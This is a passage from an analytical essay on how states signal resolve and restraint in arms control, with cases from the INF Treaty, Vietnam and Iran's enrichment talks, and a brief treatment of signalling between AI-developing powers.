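Some evidence suggests that politicians respond in a similar way. In a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, judged a country more resolved when it either tied its hands or sank costs. However, people don't always act on such judgements. In the games in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but opponents gave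 way just as often to players who hadn't sunk costs. So a signal can distinguish more resolved actors from less resolved ones and still fail if the receiver ignores it.

### An application to AI

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a brief in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply all four mechanisms to AI. They suggest public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Their instalment costs include tools that account for the chips in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems. They list investments in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, as reducible costs. Such models are costly to develop, but a developer might recover some of the cost later.

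The brief also discusses Anthropic, an AI company that held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something of similar ability. The brief presents this delay as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a race.

These examples show that a government or company can pay to look careful, but that meets only half of Spence's condition. A reckless developer would also want interpretable models, because they are easier to fix. A delay costs a cautious company revenue, but a company whose product wasn't ready would also have delayed. Chip accounting looks more promising, for the same reason as the inspectors outside the missile factory. It inconveniences a government that is keeping to a limit on training, but could ruin one that is secretly breaking it.

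Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also acknowledge that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals have unintended costs. When the United States promotes AI that respects human rights and privacy, for example, it may alienate partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that signalling requires openness, which conflicts with the need for privacy and security.

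### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

Tying hands depends on somebody punishing the leader who backs down. Political scientists call this punishment *audience costs*, and most have studied the domestic kind, in which voters turn against a leader who doesn't carry out a threat. In a 2007 survey experiment by Michael Tomz, Americans who read about an imaginary crisis thought worse of a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start.

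Historians of real crises have had trouble finding the same effect. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any in which domestic audience costs mattered much. Leaders preferred vague warnings that left them a way out. Voters cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether the leader had been consistent, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to reason about democratic politics as the theory requires. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached much the same conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands, goes further and argues that states avoid tying their hands altogether because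 they fear being dragged into the wrong war.

President Obama said in 2012 that Syria would cross a red line if it used its chemical weapons. When evidence of their use emerged, Borghard and Snyder examined in *Evading Invasion* whether audience costs would now compel him to act. After a much larger attack in August 2013, Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, found little support there or among the public, and settled for a deal in which Syria would surrender its chemical weapons. His critics in Washington attacked him for not carrying out his threat, but most voters had not wanted him to.

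Defenders of the theory have two main replies. One is that sensible leaders don't make threats they would be punished for abandoning, so the punishment seldom appears in the historical record. The other is that a leader who spends weeks persuading the public that a stand is necessary may create a demand for it and then suffer for not meeting it, even if the public doesn't care about consistency for its own sake.

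Both replies are reasonable, though the first makes the theory very hard to test, and accepting the second means giving up the narrow claim that voters punish inconsistency as such. The experiments and the histories are also compatible, because voters may dislike a broken threat when a survey describes one, yet rarely face a threat clear enough to count as broken. A public commitment therefore gives outsiders better evidence of a government's intentions when it is specific, and when the people who would have to punish a breach wanted the policy in the first place.

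### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Almost all of this research concerns threats. A state that makes a threat wants to look more willing to fight than its opponent thinks, but a state that wants an arms agreement usually has to show that it won't exploit the other side's restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why reassurance is the harder task.

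As a rising power grows, its threats become more believable because it will be even more willing to fight later, but its friendly gestures become less believable because it may be behaving well only until it is strong enough to stop. Reassurance also carries a risk for honest senders. A resolved state can often make threats that would hurt only a bluffer, but the obvious way to show peaceful intentions is to give up weapons, which leaves even a sincere state more vulnerable. Sincere states therefore hesitate, and their behaviour looks more like that of insincere ones. Yoder's last point is that the receiver often can't tell which issue lies behind a gesture, and so can't tell whether the gesture concerns something it cares about. A state bargaining over threats gains by revealing what matters most to it, whereas a hostile state offering reassurance gains by pretending that its friendly acts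 concern issues the receiver values highly and its hostile acts concern minor ones.

The people interpreting an actor's actions may also be biased. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) found in a survey experiment that Americans readily take another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but are more sceptical of friendlier signals.

### A leading AI power and a frightened rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme version of this problem, in which the United States is about to build AI that would give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible. But a rival that believed it was might attack first, so the United States would want to show that it would not use the advantage to destroy other states.

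In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first chooses how costly a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the leading state gets its advantage and either exploits it or leaves it alone. For illustration, say each side loses 10 in a war. If the leading state exploits its advantage, the rival loses 40, and the leading state gains 50 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If the leading state leaves its advantage alone, both sides get 0.

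Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one here. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 10 to be believed, because avoiding war saves it 10. An aggressive state would accept up to 60, because it avoids the war and also gets to exploit its advantage. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state from signalling would also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

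Tying hands can protect a rival without revealing whether the leading state is aggressive. Suppose the leading state promises not to exploit its advantage and arranges a penalty that it suffers only if it breaks the promise. Exploitation is worth 50 to an aggressive state. If the penalty is 30, that state still gains 20 by exploiting, so it makes the promise and later breaks it. If the penalty is 50 or more, it gains nothing by exploiting, so both types of state make the promise and keep it. The rival is then safe, although it never learns which type it faced.

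Tying hands does reveal a state's type in one case. An aggressive state might prefer to fight now rather than leave its advantage unused and let its rival catch up. If the penalty for breaking the promise is also large enough, the aggressive state refuses to make the promise, and only restrained states make it. The rival then learns that the state is aggressive by ending up at war with it.

It is hard to find a penalty of that size. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. They do cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) suggesting that audience costs can make assurances credible. Foreign governments could do little to a state that had already outgrown them. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as placing assets in escrow with a third party. The United States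 might keep a large stock of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. In the model, the deposit has to be at least as large as the gain from exploitation, but a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. A powerful enough state might also take the chips back.

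Governments also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. They calculate how likely a restrained state must be to turn aggressive before its rival attacks anyway. The threshold is the rival's cost of war divided by its loss from exploitation, which here is 10/40, or 25%. The calculation assumes that the changed state would exploit its advantage despite the penalty. If the penalty were large enough to deter the new leaders too, the change would do no harm. A type shift therefore does more damage to signals that only reveal what today's leaders want than to arrangements that would bind their successors.

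Patell and Guest are not entirely pessimistic, because the rival doesn't need certainty, only a risk below the same 25% threshold. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The total risk is about 22%, so the rival has reason to wait. In that situation, fairly weak measures could matter. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, writing respect for national sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more oversight of covert action. They warn that some measures could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might be taken as a sign that such weapons are close.

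### The Soviet Union in 1987 and 1988

The best-known attempt at reassurance in arms control came from the Soviet Union when it was in decline. In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union also accepted on-site inspection, which it had resisted for decades, and allowed American inspectors to live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. A year later, at the United Nations, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, roughly a tenth, without asking for anything in return.

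The political scientist Andrew Kydd reads these steps, along with the withdrawal from Afghanistan, as costly signals that worked. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he argues that a trustworthy state can win over a suspicious one with gestures that an untrustworthy state would find too risky. A Soviet Union that still hoped to dominate Europe would not have wanted to weaken its army there or invite Americans to its factories. With a series of these gestures, Gorbachev gradually persuaded Western governments that he did not hope to dominate Europe.

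In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue instead that economic stagnation and a crushing military burden left Soviet leaders of any outlook with little choice but to retreat. If so, a hostile Soviet Union might have made many of the same cuts to gain time to recover, and treating the cuts as evidence of sincerity risks mistaking constraint for preference. Suppose 90% of sincere governments in Gorbachev's position would have cut their troops, and 60% of hostile ones would have done the same. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so an analyst who had put the chance of sincerity at 30% should have raised it to about 39%.

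The details of the concessions help to choose between the two readings, though some support one and some the other. The unequal numbers in the INF Treaty are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union destroyed more missiles because it had more, and in exchange the United States gave up its Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Those could reach Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles that the treaty banned could not reach Washington. Even a hostile Soviet government might have liked that trade. Moscow had turned down a similar offer from Reagan in 1981, but the Pershings had not yet arrived.

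The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspection is better evidence of sincerity, because inspection saved it no money and would have hurt a cheating government far more than an honest one. Accepting inspection showed an intention to keep this treaty, but not necessarily anything broader about Soviet aims.

The troop cuts come closest to supporting Kydd. Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to force river crossings. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed these forces most. If he had only wanted to save money, he could have disbanded half-empty divisions deep inside the Soviet Union instead. Economic weakness explains why he wanted a smaller army, but it explains much less well why he started with the forces most useful for a surprise attack.

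In January 1989, Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, was still unconvinced and suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance. This view was defensible on the evidence he had then. But he didn't have to settle Gorbachev's motives to see some benefit in the cuts, because withdrawing the tanks would make a surprise attack harder for any Soviet leader, even an insincere one.

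## Asking what an actor will pay, risk or forgo

Like Scowcroft, analysts can often leave an actor's motives unsettled and ask a narrower question about its *cost tolerance*, which is the most it will pay, risk or forgo to achieve or avoid a given outcome. What state B wants is hard to establish, because B wants many things and would trade some of them for others. Evidence about its cost tolerance is easier to find.

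Suppose country B runs a plant that makes plutonium for bombs, and other governments have imposed sanctions to get it closed. An analyst could ask how much B's government would let the country lose each year for the next five years rather than close the plant permanently and have the sanctions lifted.

Changing any part of that question may change the answer. B's generals might accept heavier losses than its finance minister, especially if the losses fall on other people. B might refuse to close the plant for good but agree to a two-year pause. It might close the plant in return for an end to sanctions but not for nothing, and it might bear a loss for one year but not for ten. Bueno de Mesquita's *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011) includes a rival's resolve at different levels of loss among the things analysts find hard to learn.

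### Paying, risking and forgoing

An actor *pays* when it uses up resources. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

An actor *risks* something when it accepts a chance of loss, usually measured as the probability of the loss times its size. For an actor that is neutral about risk, a one-in-three chance of losing 300 is as bad as a certain loss of 100. When President Kennedy blockaded Cuba in 1962, he put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Only the risk added by the blockade counts, because leaving the Soviet missiles in Cuba would also have carried some danger.

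An actor *forgoes* something when it gives up the best alternative to what it chose. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974, and went without most foreign nuclear trade until suppliers made an exception for it in 2008. It kept its freedom to build weapons but gave up reactors and fuel it could otherwise have bought.

An analyst can easily count the same cost twice. If B spends $1 billion on its plant instead of on hospitals, the money and the forgone hospitals are the same cost.

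### Putting bounds on the answer

Suppose B has to decide each year whether to keep its plutonium plant. The table shows the cost of keeping it in each of two successive years, in billions of dollars.

| Cost of keeping the plant | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running it (paid) | 1 | 1 |
| Trade lost to sanctions (forgone) | 4 | 4 |
| Foreign reactor fuel offered in exchange for closure (forgone) | 0 | 2 |
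| Chance of an air strike that would cost 30 (risked) | 10% × 30 = 3 | 20% × 30 = 6 |
| Total | 8 | 13 |
| B's decision | Keeps the plant | Closes it |

In year 1 B knowingly bears a cost of 8, so the plant must be worth at least 8 a year to it. In year 2 B gives way when the cost reaches 13, so the plant is worth no more than 13. If nothing else about B has changed, the plant is worth between 8 and 13 a year to it.

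The lower bound depends on what B expected. If B had thought the chance of an air strike in year 1 was only 2%, the expected loss from a strike would have been 0.6 and the bound would fall to 5.6. Turning down an offer is also weaker evidence if B expected a better one the following month, because B was then comparing the two. The upper bound holds only if B closed the plant by choice and intends to leave it closed. If the plant had broken down, or B had a second one hidden elsewhere, its agreement would be much weaker evidence.

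Past costs don't belong in the table, because B can't recover them whatever it decides. Suppose B starts building a plant that it values at 15 and expects to cost 10. After spending the 10, it learns that finishing the plant will cost another 10. It should carry on, because it can still get something worth 15 for 10. An analyst who adds up the spending would conclude that the plant is worth at least 20 to B, but B values it at 15 and wouldn't have started if it had known the full cost. B's decisions show only that the plant is worth at least 10 to it, the cost it expected each time.

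Real governments may not be so disciplined. Crooked Timber's *Pro-war bias* (2007), a blog post that draws on psychological research, argues that people who are losing a war will accept a high chance of greater losses for a small chance of breaking even. It adds that governments rarely ask what else they could have done with the resources, as they do at least imperfectly in ordinary budgeting. Such a government may keep committing resources to an outcome it doesn't value highly, so an analyst who judged by its persistence would set the lower bound too high.

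### The price of giving something up

Economists distinguish *willingness to pay*, the most an actor would give to gain something, from *willingness to accept*, the least it would take to part with it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants, who could sell them to the others. The owners typically wanted about twice as much for a mug as the others would pay. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later found that the gap disappeared when they trained participants carefully, so researchers still dispute how much of it reflects a real dislike of losing things.

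States have other reasons to demand more for a capability than they would have paid for it. A state with only $5 billion can't pay $20 billion for missiles, but it can refuse $20 billion for missiles it already owns. It may have planned its defences around them. Rebuilding them later might take years, during which rivals could make new demands. Its leaders may also have told the public that the missiles are essential, which would make it embarrassing to give them up.

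So a state may demand more to surrender a weapon than it gave up to acquire it, or less if circumstances have changed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them around 1990, when its leaders no longer saw much use for them.

### The search for a breaking point

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, applied cost tolerance to war. A country can win by enduring more harm as well as by inflicting more. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his people for every soldier they lost, but would tire first. However, willingness to suffer doesn't usually outweigh strength. Rosen studied 40 international wars and found that the stronger side was still the favourite when it had lower cost tolerance, at odds of about 60 to 40.

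In Vietnam, American leaders similarly assumed that the North and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, would give up the war in the South if they lost enough men, particularly since the North could survive as a state without conquering the South. At the end of 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought there was an even chance of success by early 1967. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, asked whether the assumption had been foolish, and compared the Communists' losses with those in other wars.

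The official American count was 950,765 Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974. Officers had good reasons to inflate it, and Pentagon analysts thought it was at least 30% too high. Mueller settled on 500,000 to 600,000, close to the half million that the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap had conceded in a 1969 interview. That was 2.5 to 3% of a population of 20 million, made up of the North's 16 million people and about 4 million southerners whom Mueller counted as on its side. His figures for the other wars come from Singer and Small's data set of 100 international wars since 1816.

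| Side and war | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War | 5.6% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% each |
| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese Communists | 2.5–3% |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| China and North Korea combined, Korean War | under 0.2% |

Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in these wars had lost as much as 2%. Mueller concluded that the American leaders had made a reasonable mistake, because almost every other country would have stopped sooner.

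The percentage depends heavily on who is counted in the population. It would fall to between 1.7 and 2% if the population included everyone in South Vietnam, and rise to between 3.1 and 3.8% if it included only the North. Even the lowest figure is above Japan's, so Mueller's conclusion still holds.

The war set a lower bound on the losses the Communists would bear but no upper bound, because they never gave up. Mueller thought their breaking point might have been only slightly higher, at 4 or 5% of the population, or close to extermination. Some American commanders believed that the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972 had finally brought them to it. Their evidence included an American prisoner's report that his guards had turned pale.

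In a comment on Mueller, Richard Betts argued that Mueller had understated what was at stake for North Vietnam. Its leaders saw the south as part of their own country, while the United States was defending a distant ally. Betts also thought the war was less about breaking points than about "bending points", where a side scales down its ambitions without abandoning them. In January 1973 North Vietnam signed a peace accord that postponed its victory, and the United States dropped its demand that northern troops leave the south. The accord puts an upper bound on what the North would bear for a quick victory, but not on what it would bear for eventual unification, which it achieved by force two years later.

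Joshua Kertzer raises a more basic difficulty in *Resolve in International Politics* (2016). Writers often say that the United States lost in Vietnam because it was less resolved, and their evidence that it was less resolved is that it lost. To avoid this circular argument, an analyst has to measure resolve separately from the outcome. Kertzer also distinguishes resolve from desire, defining resolve as how firmly an actor holds to an aim when tempted to back down. In his account, resolve depends both on what is at stake and on the actor's own traits, such as patience, self-control and concern for honour.

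*Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019), a set of lecture slides, summarises how Kertzer studied resolve through a laboratory experiment and a national survey experiment on how Americans respond to military interventions, followed by an analysis of great-power interventions from 1946 to 2003. He found that traits were especially important and that resolve still mattered when he measured it independently of outcomes. *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (Kertzer 2017) reports that people's attitudes to time and risk help explain which costs of war weigh most with them. An estimate of cost tolerance therefore applies to particular leaders in a particular situation, and their successors might give up much sooner over the same stakes.

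### What an actor is able to do

How much risk an actor takes also depends on its other options. Kenkel and Schram's *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (2024) shows this with two versions of a simple game. A defender tries to keep a prize worth 1 from a challenger. A mild response secures 40% of the prize with a 5% chance of starting a war, and a strong response secures 75% with a 20% chance. A defender is more resolved if it suffers less in a war.

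In the first version, war is worth −1 to the resolved defender and −2 to the unresolved one. For the resolved defender, the strong response is worth 0.20 × (−1) + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.40 and the mild one 0.33, so it responds strongly. For the unresolved defender, the strong response is worth 0.20 and the mild one 0.28, so it responds mildly. An observer would be right to infer more resolve from more risk-taking.

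In the second version, the resolved defender loses 0.1 from war and the unresolved defender loses 0.3. Each response also brings a direct loss that depends on the defender's capabilities. The resolved defender loses 0.1 from the mild response and 0.4 from the strong one. The unresolved defender is bad at limited measures and loses 0.45 and 0.5. Now the resolved defender does better with the mild response (0.275 against 0.18), and the unresolved one does better with the strong response (0.04 against −0.085). The less resolved defender runs four times the risk of war, because the mild response would reduce its direct loss by only 0.05. Kenkel and Schram suggest that North Korea may be in a similar position, willing to raise nuclear risks but with few effective conventional options.

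The same caution applies to the terms an actor finally accepts, which partly reflect how much harm each side could do. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, shows that two fully informed states may still fight a destructive war before they agree, because each can harm the other.

How much an actor will endure matters more for some aims than for others. Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate what victory will take when the outcome depends more on the other side's resolve. According to the Scholars Strategy Network profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, major powers that intervened for aims they could achieve by force alone succeeded 75% of the time and took 15 months on average. When they needed the target to comply, they succeeded in under half of cases and took 36 months. Most arms control also depends on the target's compliance.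 Bombers can destroy an enrichment plant, for example, but they can't easily stop its owner from building another.

### Iran's enrichment programme

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7% found in nature. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. For two decades other governments have tried to find out how much Iran's leaders would let their country bear to keep enriching uranium on its own soil.

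In 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment while they negotiated, but it resumed in early 2006. The United Nations Security Council then demanded another suspension and imposed sanctions, and in 2012 the United States and the European Union targeted Iran's oil exports with sanctions of their own. The US Treasury estimated in 2015 that Iran had lost more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012, or roughly $50 billion a year. The Treasury wanted to show that its sanctions worked, but the losses were certainly large. Iran kept enriching despite them.

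In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in exchange for relief from many of these sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and run no more than 5,060 enrichment centrifuges at its main plant at Natanz. It had previously installed about 19,000 in total. It also shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment in 2012 and 2013 suggests that having some enrichment was worth at least as much to its leaders as the losses they expected from refusing. Its acceptance of limits in 2015 suggests that keeping the larger programme was worth less to them than the sanctions relief they expected from shrinking it. Iran had mainly refused to stop enriching altogether, but an analyst who looked only at the sanctions it had endured might have concluded that it would never accept limits.

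The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency estimate reported in Okaz's *خلافات حول مصير اليورانيوم* ("Disputes over the fate of the uranium"). That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. That spring, American negotiators had demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, and Iran had refused. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites.

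In 2026 Iran refused to give up uranium enrichment even while it was at war with the United States. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported that the June talks centred on enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. Times of Oman's *Iran-US deal* (2026) reported that President Trump said a memorandum could be imminent, while Iranian officials said they had approved no draft. Later that month, Liebergen (2026), in *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, reported that Iran still said it would not give up enrichment.

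By late October a draft framework included an option to move Iran's highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). By November the talks had stalled. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile* cites a report, based on an unnamed source, that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran would negotiate over the 60% uranium but not send it abroad. He thought the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment as part of a wider settlement.

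On this evidence, Iran's reservation point on enrichment, the worst deal it would still accept, probably lies between the 2015 limits and a permanent end to enrichment. Iran accepted those limits in return for sanctions relief, but it has refused a permanent end under sanctions, after air strikes and during a war. It seems willing to consider some way of dealing with its uranium stockpile inside the country but has so far refused to export it.

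That range is wide, and both ends are uncertain. Iran accepted the 2015 limits before the United States had withdrawn from a deal, so it may want more now. It may also settle for less, since the strikes damaged much of what it would be giving up. Its refusal to export uranium shows why past acceptance is a poor guide. Iran sent low-enriched uranium abroad in 2015, but uranium enriched to 60% is much closer to weapons grade, and with its plants damaged, Iran may have few other bargaining assets left.

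Iran may have refused a permanent end to enrichment because it expected a better offer. Araghchi's statements are part of the bargaining, and he risks little by making them. Nor can an analyst treat everything Iran has suffered as a measure of what it would bear to keep enriching. The strikes of June 2025 came in the middle of negotiations, so Iran may not have expected them when it refused American terms that spring. Damage it didn't foresee can't count towards the lower bound, though its refusals since then are stronger evidence because it knew that more attacks were possible. Some of the losses also came from disputes over missiles and regional allies. Governments can endure sanctions for reasons that have little to do with a weapon, as Iraq did in the 1990s, and the leaders who decide to endure them rarely suffer the worst of the hardship.

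Iran may also refuse because it doubts that the United States would keep a deal. Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later and war resumed, and said that fighting had restarted 15 days after the June ceasefire. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita, a militant group deciding whether to negotiate with a government values a successful negotiation at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued fighting at 40. If the group sees a 50% chance of success, negotiating is worth 50, so it negotiates. At 30%, negotiating is worth 30, so it keeps fighting, even though it values each outcome the same as before.

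If Iran's leaders reason in this way, their refusals are weaker evidence of attachment to enrichment than they seem. The United States could learn more about their motives by offering to deliver much of the sanctions relief before Iran gives anything up. A government held back mainly by distrust would find that offer much easier to accept, while one determined to keep enriching would probably still refuse.

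## When conduct gives the wrong answer

Iran's refusals are hard to interpret because they could reflect either distrust or attachment to enrichment. Most choices have this problem, which is the central objection to revealed preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Choices also depend on the options the actor has. An analyst can therefore infer a preference from a choice only if she already knows the actor's beliefs and options. State B might keep an old stock of nerve gas that it promised to destroy because it wants the gas, because it believes its rival has kept some, or because it can't afford to burn the gas safely.

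Some choices depend more on beliefs than others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts picking one of two sweets, which may reflect little except taste, with choosing a course of higher education, which depends on what the student expects it to lead to. Decisions about weapons are much more like choosing a degree course.

The options on offer can also change what the chooser believes. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a visitor who would happily stay for tea goes home when his friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. His choices break Samuelson's consistency condition, though he likes tea as much as he did before. Similarly, a government that would have accepted a cap on its missiles might walk out if its rival suggested, as an alternative, that it disband its air force.

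### Racing without wanting a race

The objection is strongest when each actor's best choice leads to a result neither wants. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to limit a new weapon or race to build it. The table lists the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the numbers that Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, uses. If B limits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by limiting. So A does better by racing in either case. If A thinks B will limit with probability *p*, then

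racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

limiting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

and racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is. B reasons in the same way. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 from a mutual limit.

A prefers a mutual limit to an arms race, though an observer might infer the opposite from its conduct. A never chose between those outcomes, because it controlled only its own policy. Lehtinen retells Hausman's example of this from *Pride and Prejudice*. Mr Darcy can decide whether to propose to Elizabeth, but she decides whether to accept. He would much rather be accepted than refused, but he never gets to choose between the two. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) makes the same point about the dilemma, where each player has preferences about what the other does.

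An unwilling state would rather race even if its rival verifiably stopped, perhaps because its generals expect to win. It might value a mutual race at 3 and a mutual limit at 2, and the other outcomes as A does. Like A, it races whatever its rival does. Willing and unwilling states both race when there is no agreement, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and racing provides no evidence about *conditional acceptance*, the willingness to accept a limit if others verifiably accept it too.

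Under a verified agreement, if cheating would quickly lead the other side to race as well, the choice is roughly between both limiting and both racing. A prefers the limit, by 3 to 2, and the unwilling state prefers the race by the same margin. Verification doesn't have to be perfect. If B would catch A cheating with probability *d* and then race too, cheating is worth 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) to A, which is less than the 3 A gets when both limit, once *d* is above one half.

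Some economists would reject this way of talking about preferences. Ken Binmore holds that the numbers in such a table merely record choices. On his view, an analyst writes 4 for one outcome and 3 for another because she has learned that A would race if it knew that B was limiting. Lehtinen replies that A never makes that choice in the game, since it doesn't know what B will do, so the numbers must describe hypothetical choices. And if hypothetical choices count, so does A's choice of a mutual limit over a mutual race. Lehtinen makes this point only to show that Binmore's argument proves too much, but a treaty negotiator needs that comparison.

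In principle, an outsider could learn more by watching the same players choose from different sets of options. Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, worked out the conditions that observed outcomes must meet to fit a standard theory of how people play games. But as Lehtinen says of this kind of research, testing such a theory requires seeing what the players do each time one of them loses an option. No one can observe, for example, what each side would have done in the Cold War if the Soviet Union had had no missiles.

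The same mistake can occur in a negotiation. Suppose B may propose a strict limit or a loose one, and A then accepts or refuses. B values the strict limit at 3, the loose one at 2 and no deal at 0. A values the loose limit at 4, no deal at 3 and the strict limit at 2. B proposes the loose limit because A would refuse the strict one, but an observer might think B prefers the loose limit. Lehtinen describes a game with this structure and these payoffs.

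Restraint can also mislead. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that two prisoners might both cooperate out of a sense of duty, although each would gain by betraying the other. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their conduct would wrongly conclude that neither was tempted to betray. Likewise, a government that obeys a law against a weapon may seem content with a limit it would much rather escape.

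### Better evidence of conditional acceptance

An analyst can't tell from an arms race alone whether a state in it would accept a limit, and the same is true of the contest between the United States and China over AI chips. The most useful evidence is other actions that benefit a state mainly if an agreement follows.

Paying for verification research is some evidence that a government might accept an agreement. From 1959 the United States funded Project Vela, which developed ways of detecting nuclear explosions. A government determined never to accept a test ban would have had less reason to fund it, but still some, since the same instruments help to spy on a rival's tests. Rehearsing an inspection is similar evidence. In 2009 British and Norwegian officials practised verifying the dismantlement of a mock warhead in Norway.

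An actor can also make a reciprocal offer. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not do so. Such an offer is evidence of willingness only if the other side might accept it. The unwilling state described above loses 1 if its rival takes up an offer of mutual restraint. If it puts the chance of that at 5%, its expected loss is only 0.05, and the good publicity may well outweigh that. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.8. An offer with terms that the rival has already rejected many times is therefore poor evidence of willingness, while one that meets the rival's main objections is much better.

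### Divided governments, hidden conduct, staged acts and shifting power

Revealed preference treats the chooser as a single mind, but a government's members may disagree. Suppose a foreign minister ranks a treaty first, no change second and a military build-up third. The defence minister ranks the build-up first, the treaty second and no change third. The interior minister, who dislikes foreign inspectors above all, ranks no change first, the build-up second and the treaty third. Two ministers prefer the treaty to no change, two prefer no change to the build-up, and two prefer the build-up to the treaty. The cabinet's decision therefore depends on which options come to a vote and in what order. Although each minister is consistent, the cabinet has no settled preference for an outsider to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a related result by Steedman and Krause, who showed that no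 rule for combining several rankings into one can meet four plausible conditions and still guarantee a complete and consistent ranking.

Officials may also disobey. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that people at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin anyway. A foreign spy who found the vials in 1972 would reasonably have concluded that Nixon was cheating.

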